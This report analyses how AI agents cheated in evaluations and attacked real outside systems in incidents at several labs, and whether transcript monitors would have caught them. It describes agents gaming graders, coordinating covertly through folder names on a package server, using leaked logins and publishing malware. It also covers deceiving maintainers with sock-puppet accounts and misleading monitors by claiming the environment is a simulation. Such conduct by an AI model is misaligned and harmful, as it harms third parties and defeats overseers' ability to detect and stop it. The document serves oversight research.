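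METR's post does not explain how METR detected the cheating, but its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes its earlier approach. For some tasks, METR examined runs with unusually high scores. For tasks that only gave a pass or a fail, it had another model read the agent's output and report anything suspicious. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs. When METR compared the methods on one set of runs, both found the same two cases of reward hacking, the model found two more, and the search of high scores found one more. The overlap suggests there were about six cases, including one that both methods missed, though the numbers are far too small for a reliable estimate.

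METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's ability largely from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. These suggested that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. By detecting the cheating, METR avoided publishing a meaningless figure of 270 hours, but it still could not determine how the model would have done without cheating.

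### How often models cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measures cheating in cybersecurity tasks. An agent has to find a "flag", a secret string of letters and numbers, by hacking into a simulated system. Each task sets limits on what the agent may do. AISI counted an agent as cheating if it went outside those limits or broke an explicit rule to take a shortcut. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat.

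AISI used a language model as a monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions and label both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how many cases of cheating the monitor missed, it used cases that people had identified. The results are minimum figures because the monitor may still have missed some cases.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

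| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 17%. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of the model's training matter more.

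These are attempts to cheat, and most may have no effect on a score. AISI says it reviews the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes and, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone uncaught in the results. CAISI reports much lower figures for successful cheating. Agents solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on the hacking benchmark Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, they did so by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by disabling checks in 0.2%.

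CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method. Three AI reviewers received each transcript with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, and rated their confidence that it showed cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed every case where the cheating succeeded. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly.

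An average over several models can also hide a problem with one of them. CAISI found five cases on SWE-bench Verified in which a model passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. All five came from OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the five models examined. It attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was about 1%.

AISI found that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, although asking them would take much less work than reading transcripts. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides how much to write for each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

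The July agents, some of which ran on the same model, were much more open. The difference probably comes from the tasks again, since an agent can search the internet for an answer with a single command and hardly needs to plan it. The true share of cheating with no sign in the reasoning could be higher than 40%, because AISI's monitor checked the reasoning as well as the actions, and silent cheating would have been harder to detect.

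The most serious case in AISI's study came from a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had accidentally set it up wrong. The agent wrote a program and ran it on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. Judged by its score alone, the run would have looked like an ordinary failure.

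## Would reading the transcripts have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the four conditions because OpenAI has published the dates of the signals that came before it and METR has examined what the agents wrote. OpenAI had kept the transcripts, so recording was rarely the problem. The important questions are who noticed the signals at the time, how they interpreted them, and whether a response would have stopped the agents.

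### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a flag as proof. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but shared a package server, Artifactory. From 7 July, OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of runs. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack used an internal research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

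On 8 July, agents discovered that they could send each other messages by creating folders on Artifactory with the message as the folder's name. About 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July. Within hours of the discovery, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and METR believes they could have passed by submitting it. But they expected a grader to read their transcripts, and some thought that Hugging Face might hold the grader's code or records of other agents' runs.

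On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's production servers to reveal confidential data, and hundreds of others stopped work on their own projects to join in. About 700 agents took part, running commands on 41 production servers and downloading four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

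Activity had already fallen sharply by then. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and all 11 that METR's analysis agents classed as the main coordinators were gone by early that day. METR thinks an outside process killed them, but does not know which. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so its monitoring was not the reason they stopped.

### Impossible tasks

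Many of the agents that started the cheating had a task they could not do. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Since there are only 198 unsolved tasks, the agents can have discussed at most about 213 tasks in total, including no more than 15 of the 700 that some model had solved.

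An agent with an impossible task has no honest way to finish and may have a large unused budget. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when their task was harder and when they reasoned for longer, and it had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products allow. According to METR, the agents' search for other versions of the software, or for instructions online, led them to Artifactory, where they found each other.

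OpenAI could have identified suspicious tasks from the scores alone, since a task that no model ever passes stands out in a table of results. It is harder to tell whether such a task is impossible or just very difficult, and a test of maximum ability needs very difficult tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve in the intended way. If they are right, models have found correct answers to at least 70 of these by some other route, so a list of unsolved tasks would leave those out.

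Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented much of the cheating in July, but the behavior began before this test. Agents first misused Artifactory in May, during training tasks that depended on files they could not reach.

### The signals and who saw them

The table lists the main signals that OpenAI reports, with the number of days between each one and the first breach of Hugging Face on 11 July.

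| Date (2026) | Signal | Who noticed at the time | Response | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet through Artifactory | No one named | – | 64 |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on Artifactory for other agents | No one named | – | 60 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | An internal team, at around this time | None reported | 46 |
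| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory | No one named | – | 15 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a scan of the research network | On-call responders, who trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board | They advise that the run need not stop | 14 |
| 5 July | An alert follows Artifactory's failure under the agents' traffic | Responders, who find that agents control the server | They take it offline and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July | 6 |
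| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board | No one named | – | 3 |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | Responders | They begin to stop the runs within six hours | 8 days too late |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face logins among the agents' files | Responders, together with Hugging Face | OpenAI blocks the test completely | 9 days too late |

In the note of 12 May, an agent asked for a missing protein database: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across notes like this the next day and began to add their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login for Artifactory, so they did not have to break into anything.

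Some of the agents' activity in May was very similar to the July attack. On 13 May, an agent that needed the same file used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to look for it. On 26 May, agents found six exposed logins, used them to create a repository, and set up a relay on Hugging Face that let them reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it happened in an unrelated research project. Still, anyone who had read those transcripts would have known 46 days before the attack that OpenAI's agents might use other people's Hugging Face accounts to get a file they needed.

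Hugging Face was not the first outside victim. On 9 July, agents had already broken into a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. OpenAI would have had two days less than the day counts above to prevent that break-in as well.

### Unread transcripts and facts that went no further

| Signal | Recorded | Read or noticed | Recognised | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
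| 8–13 May: first attempts and notes | Yes | No known reader | – | – |
| 26 May: internet access | Yes | Yes | Partly | No known action |
| 27 June: network scan | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| 5 July: server failure | Yes | Yes | As a break-in, but not as coordination | Yes, but tests resumed |
| 8–10 July: new board, first outside break-ins | Yes | No known reader | – | – |
| 19 July: attack on OpenAI's own systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, too late for Hugging Face |

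In early May, and again from 8 to 10 July, agents described what they were doing in transcripts that apparently nobody read. Reading them could have made a real difference. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, but it used them mainly on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on training runs and evaluations.

In late May and June, by contrast, people at OpenAI already knew some of the most important facts. A team had seen an agent use the message board and had also seen forbidden internet access. The responders of 27 June understood that agents were using Artifactory both to communicate and to move around the network. Yet according to OpenAI, when staff repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or recognize the significance of the communication. A short summary of their colleagues'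 findings might have helped those leaders, but more transcripts would not have helped much.

OpenAI does not explain why the responders let the run continue on 27 June. They may have been reassured because it was a hacking test, in which one would expect an agent to scan a network. The same alert would have been much harder to dismiss if the agent had been given a spreadsheet task. The agents' reasoning, unlike a network log, often made clear which machines they were allowed to attack. METR quotes an agent in the July runs that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

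The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from security or systems monitoring, and OpenAI does not credit any of its early discoveries to someone reading a transcript. OpenAI also had help discovering the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July was about a separate run, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face logins that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in.

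More than eight days passed between the first breach and that alert. Keys that the attackers had left on Artifactory stayed there throughout, and agents in the run of 19 July used them to regain administrator access. Agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets that day, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The delay therefore harmed OpenAI too, and a few more days might have given the agents a chance to interfere with its monitoring.

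### A repair that lasted about three hours

A warning 14 or 46 days before the attack might not have prevented it, because OpenAI responded six days before and the attack still happened. On 5 and 6 July, staff removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the routes the agents had exploited, and limited the requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. The rebuilt server did not contain the old messages.

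The earliest runs in METR's collection began around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached an outside website again. The new message board worked without the login that OpenAI had removed, because agents could create folders with only the minimal permissions they needed to install packages.

The responders treated the problem as a set of holes in a server and closed the ones they found. This was reasonable for an ordinary break-in by an outsider, who may give up or go elsewhere. But OpenAI was about to start tens of thousands of agents on the same kind of task, and all of them could still write to the same server. Most of the trouble also came from a model that habitually looked for such holes. If the people in charge had understood this, they could have given each agent its own package store, left out the research model, or at least watched the new server for messages.

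The messages would have been easy to monitor because they were folder names on a server. OpenAI had just rebuilt that server and had good reason to distrust it. METR counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents in the first three hours after the first message on the main board. Anyone who listed the newly created folders would have seen the messages, without needing a model to read the transcripts.

### What the training runs showed

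OpenAI's search after the attack covered millions of earlier runs, from both training and evaluation. Besides the rise in cheating, it showed that agents in one training run increasingly probed parts of the system outside their task.

OpenAI also looked for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during one training run, so counting incidents alone would not have revealed a sharp rise in more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have. OpenAI's chart uses an enlarged scale for the serious cases, so they were probably still rare.

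OpenAI had sometimes rewarded this behaviour during training without knowing it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to get at the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular update time, which the website offered no way to set. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and was also rewarded.

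The notes may have started innocently, since agents sometimes wrote to shared systems to store something for later or to test how the system worked. When other agents found these traces, some inferred that they were not alone and could ask for help. OpenAI thinks its models readily drew this conclusion because it had trained them to work together through an official tool.

According to OpenAI, the research model was in training while agents could use the board and reach the internet through Artifactory. If staff had closed these routes in May and stopped rewarding their use, the model might have had less practice with them by July. The signals in May were therefore valuable for more than the extra days of warning, because acting on them could have changed how the agents behaved. By July, a warning could only have led OpenAI to stop the agents.

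However, OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran this search. A reviewer in May might not have thought to count messages in a package store. But the note of 12 May was in plain English, and a monitor asked a very general question, such as whether the agent did anything outside its task, would have had a good chance of flagging it.

### Would the present monitor have given a day's notice?

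OpenAI claims its current chain-of-thought monitoring, if it had been running at the time, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company's timeline shows what the agents had done by then.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours before the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach an outside website | 77 |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in the environment of Modal's customer | 44 |
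| 9 July, 18:59 | Agents use a leaked login at an unnamed storage service | 34 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find the 14 Hugging Face logins | 19 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First breach of a Hugging Face server | 0 |

If the page had come more than 24 hours ahead, the agents would not yet have had those 14 logins. But if it had come only 25 hours ahead, it would have been too late to stop the agents from using the systems or accounts of the two other organisations. OpenAI does not specify which activity would have triggered the page. It is unclear why OpenAI claims one day's warning rather than three, since agents were already on the internet 77 hours ahead. OpenAI may be cautious, or the monitor may have missed the early activity or rated it as minor.

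The monitor would probably have noticed something, because the agents reasoned so openly. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent refused to join because it judged another agent's uploads to Hugging Face malicious, so anyone reading that transcript would have learned of the attack.

So many agents took part that even a small random sample of transcripts would probably have included some of theirs. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. If 20,000 agents were running, a number assumed here for illustration, the chance of finding at least one of the 533 would be about 24% with ten random transcripts and 93% with 100. At the prices used earlier, a model could have read 100 long transcripts for $300 to $1,500. OpenAI's monitor reads far more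 than 100, so it would have had to be very poor to miss all of these agents.

The claim's main weakness is that OpenAI built the monitor after the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight has helped it find the kind of behaviour seen in this incident. A monitor improved using knowledge of an attack should do well on that attack, but this doesn't show how well it would do on the next one.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor flags all 1,200 agents that used the board and 1% of the other 18,800. It then raises 188 false alarms, and 86% of its flags are correct. But on a day when 20,000 agents run and none misbehaves, the same monitor raises 200 flags, all of them false. Staff who had dealt with 200 false alarms every day since May might well have been slow to believe the first real one. OpenAI pages people only for the most severe alerts, which should reduce the number,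 but it doesn't report by how much. The false-alarm rate could also be higher in a hacking test than elsewhere, because every agent there writes about attacking software and the monitor has to judge whether the agent is attacking the right target.

A page would also have had to persuade the responders to stop the run. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs, so 24 hours would have been enough if the responders had taken the page equally seriously. On 27 June, the responders had the facts and two weeks to act, but did not stop the run. A page that quoted the agents' own statements would have been more alarming than a report of a network scan, and OpenAI's new rules favour pausing when staff are unsure. But the claim that someone would have been paged covers only reading the transcripts and recognising what they showed, not whether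 the responders would have stopped the run.

No outsider has checked whether reading the transcripts would have stopped the attack. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI that their investigation would not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

OpenAI could test the claim fairly with data it already has. It would give the monitor instructions written before the attack and run it over everything from that week in the order it happened, including the harmless runs. It would then report when the monitor first paged someone correctly and how many false pages came before that. Until OpenAI does this, it seems very likely that the monitor would have flagged some of the agents in time, but much less certain that OpenAI would have stopped them.

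### The reviewer OpenAI uses in its products

OpenAI makes a similar claim about auto-review, a feature of its coding product Codex. A second model checks actions that need extra permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested. In the report, OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it tested, how it chose them, or how many harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged.

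The last of these is especially important in a hacking test. OpenAI says the filters in its products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. METR also thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though it did not assess this. But the filters would also have blocked honest work on the test. A useful reviewer would have to let an agent attack its assigned target and stop it from attacking anything else.

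A reviewer that flags most dangerous actions is also much better at raising an alarm than at blocking every attempt. Suppose it catches 90% of them, and ten agents independently try the same forbidden step. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and that agent can then post its method for the others. But the chance that the reviewer flags none of the ten is one in ten billion. The July agents copied each other's methods, so their attempts were not independent, and a method that fooled the reviewer once might fool it again. Even so, the calculation is a reason to stop the whole test after a flag. If the reviewer only blocks the flagged action and the agents carry on, a group of this size will probably find a way past it.

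### What critics said and how OpenAI replied

Much of the press coverage focused on the missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The company missed signs in early May and failed to act on 27 June. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates what OpenAI wrote, which was only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The failed repair in July shows that an early response may not be enough.

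Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the monitoring inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test, and criticised OpenAI for not publishing the prompt it gave the agents. METR does report that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that other approaches would fail, so a vague prompt is probably not the explanation. The warning may have encouraged the agents to believe there was a strict grader. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the company's openness but would have preferred to be able to trust its people.

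A more serious accusation followed on 29 September. According to a New York Times article quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say that nobody was appropriately monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw these messages. The employees, whom it does not name, also said that no new security measures followed. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, called for OpenAI to replace its management.

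If this account is accurate, OpenAI's leaders knew before most of the signals in the table appeared that too few people or programs were reading the transcripts, and they put the release schedule first. The account doesn't show that they knew about the message board. An executive who rejects a general complaint about monitoring can still act on a report that agents are breaking into servers, if it reaches them.

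A later article, The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, describes complaints that began before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Five people said that staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board, and that some of those staff concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The complaints were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's secrets, so they are only indirect evidence about the July attack. An OpenAI spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show it identifying risks and responding decisively.

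OpenAI says of the attack that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Limited understanding is a fair defence for the first notes in May, which few people would have expected. It is a much weaker defence for 27 June, because the responders had already found the message board and seen agents using Artifactory to move through the network. Documents may eventually show whom the responders told, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and 15 states have instructed it to preserve its records.

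## What reviews at other laboratories and evaluators found

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Within a week, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in their own tests had attacked outsiders. Anthropic found out by reviewing stored transcripts, and AISI by following up a network alert.

### Anthropic's first review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. On 23 July, staff began looking for runs in which Claude, the company's AI model, had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. They found possible cases the same day, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents in six runs. The earliest dated from April.

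In all six runs, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a flag. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built the test environment. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew this until the review.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. In four runs it could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with nearly the same name, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 read that employees of a fictional company were supposed to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned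 about 9,000 others and broke into another company's application.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three companies on 27 July. The two companies it reached had not noticed anything, so the incidents might never have been discovered without the transcripts. Some of those transcripts had been stored since April, and Anthropic found the incidents two days after it started looking.

A random spot check would almost certainly have missed all six runs. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and a reviewer would have to read about 55,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. Anthropic's search worked because Anthropic knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

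The amount of warning gained by reading the runs live would have varied widely. Mythos 5 had decided to publish its package by about action 69, but real machines did not install it until around action 1,400. In between, it looked for an email provider that PyPI would accept and a phone number, and tried to get money to pay for the number. Anthropic reports that each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the actions were evenly spaced, someone reading live would have had 7 to 24 hours to step in.

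Opus 4.7 left much less time. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it worked on its proper target for about 1,800 actions. It found the real company at around action 1,816 and began downloading every user's email address at action 1,841. On the same assumption, those 25 actions took 7 to 25 minutes. But the company's system also contained accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. If those agents were from the other runs, someone who read the first run soon after it ended might have prevented a later run.

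### Whether the models thought their targets were real

In July, Anthropic largely took the models' reasoning at face value. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour, because the models had been told there was no internet and mostly wrote that the systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this judgement in September and now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

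| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What Anthropic found when it tested this |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | They belonged to a real company that was part of the exercise | Asked who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that it did not have permission |
| Mythos 5 | They were part of an elaborate simulation | Copies of the model that saw each tool result by itself judged 79% of the results to come from real systems |
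| Internal research model | They were in a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped | In replays from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (a fourth incident, found later) | They were machines set up for the exercise | When questioned, it never answered that they most likely belonged to an unrelated third party |

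During its run, Mythos 5 described new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The large gap between this and the copies' 79% is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the agent in the run had an instruction saying there was no internet access, which gave it good reason to start out sceptical. The copies did not have that instruction.

In a more convincing experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often.

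Mythos 5 gave up its original route only when told outright in a tool result that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

None of this proves the model was lying, since it may still have thought a simulation more likely. Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activations into text. Their output showed signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation. But the tools can produce false text, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

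The timing of a question also affected the answer. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. It almost never did so by the time it published the package, but the rate rose again to around 30% towards the end of the run. An investigator who questioned the agent only when it published the package could have concluded that it had never considered the possibility.

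Opus 4.7's reasoning was more informative, because the model wrote plainly that the website and its users were real. However, it wrongly assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic added a notice to the company's system forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model interacted with that system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were reads. An explicit prohibition in the user's message reduced the share to zero.

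The July post describes it as somewhat encouraging that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. The replays suggest that this was partly luck. But when Anthropic added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### How a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its monitor for stored transcripts would have caught the first three incidents. It would have flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only around 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, so the monitor treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

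OpenAI found the opposite in its 2025 experiment, where a monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning. The reasoning helps a monitor if it openly describes the cheating, but it can make the monitor worse at catching cheating if it contains an excuse.

With the reasoning removed everywhere, the monitor would have missed the internal research model. It flagged nothing in that model's commands and results, and would have caught the model only because its reasoning eventually described the harm. An evaluator could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate a run if either version flags it. That would have worked on these three incidents, but it requires a second reading and produces more false alarms.

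### The fourth incident

Anthropic's first review missed an incident because the relevant transcripts were not among those collected. To work quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent to search for runs where Claude could have reached the internet, and the agent overlooked some. Staff found the missed runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. If Anthropic had not agreed to an outside investigation, it might have taken much longer to find them.

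The incident took place in January 2026 during another exercise by the same evaluation company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

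The model found a third party's machine and a file on it containing a password. It used the password to become an administrator, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget.

The agent had asked eight times to stop, so a reader could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the hacking. A text search for repeated attempts to abort could have found the run in January. Several of the other agents were also stuck. Opus 4.7 had failed to capture its flag, and the internal model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. Runs in which the agent can no longer reach its goal are therefore worth reviewing early, as the many impossible tasks in the Hugging Face case also suggest.

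### The search of 481 million transcripts

After this failure, Anthropic ran a far wider search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to hacking, from training environments and from subordinate agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

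This is good evidence that the archive contains no more incidents of the same kind. An agent that spends hours attacking outside systems will mention web addresses repeatedly, so the initial scan would have had many chances to select it. Claude's judgments in the next stage about what each agent had done are harder to trust.

Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the search. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so the search may have found them more easily than it would find an unfamiliar incident.

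Checking a random sample of the transcripts that the scan rejected would not help much, because there are about 472 million of them. If people read 3,000 and found no incidents, as many as about 0.1% of the rejected transcripts, or 472,000, could still contain one. Planting artificial incidents in the archive would be more informative, especially if some included a persuasive argument that everything is a simulation, given how Anthropic's own monitor reacted to Mythos 5.

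Anthropic reports only that it found nothing else as severe as the four incidents, so readers can conclude little about milder ones. The scan matched public addresses, so it could also have missed misconduct without internet access, such as an agent falsifying a tool result or attacking another machine on an internal network.

METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. It says this is what it knows so far and promises a fuller account. That is sensible, because Anthropic's initial scan also seemed complete until August.

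### The UK AI Security Institute's case

AISI's incident began on 25 July, two days after Anthropic started its review. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs altogether, and had deliberately left internet access open.

The first sign was the network alert of 28 July about traffic through Tor, and the staff running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes. AISI says the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on its access to GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. If GitHub had not restricted its access, the alert might not have come, because ordinary internet traffic was allowed.

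The alert led to one run. Reading the rest took hours and days and uncovered unsanctioned actions in nine more runs. AISI used automated screening and then manual analysis on all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in all.

The programmer Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report and reproduces its diagram of the most serious run, which lasted about 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a public project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to the project's code. To get the change accepted, it hid instructions for AI coding tools in a bug report, wrote to both maintainers under invented names, and left the next AI agent a fake message that the change had been approved.

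An outsider tested the code in a secure environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes so that the two comments would not look coordinated. The comments were public, but only the transcript showed that one agent had written both and had timed them to deceive.

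An outsider probably recognised the attack before AISI did. The outsider's public warning came during the run, and the agent still had time to argue afterwards, although AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Reading the records also showed how the runs had affected one another. Mythos 5 left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Chaos Labs reports that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an access token that another run had left behind. Sol used the account that came with it, registered with outside services and exposed a malicious server from its test machine. AISI attributes two of the 19 actions to Sol, both in one run.

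The other 17 came from Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or 21%, compared with one of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is large, but the runs were not independent because later agents found what earlier ones had left. The percentages are therefore not reliable measures of fixed traits of the models.

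Willison is not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no safety filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. AISI considers the difficulty of the task part of the explanation. In some runs, a faulty prompt gave the agent the false impression that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

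### What reading the AISI transcripts could not settle

In August, AISI could not tell when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of that question on 23 October. AISI (2026) treats the weak containment and the model's failure to respect its limits as separate problems.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the evaluation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, and advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even if the model writes that nothing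 is real.

That is sound advice for anyone reading transcripts. A reviewer who dismisses every case where the agent mentions a simulation would have dismissed the worst of these incidents. The advice also has a drawback, because in most tests the agent is right that its targets are simulated, and the evaluator may have asked it to attack them. It would make more sense to ask whether the action was within the agent's instructions, because the answer does not depend on what the agent believed.

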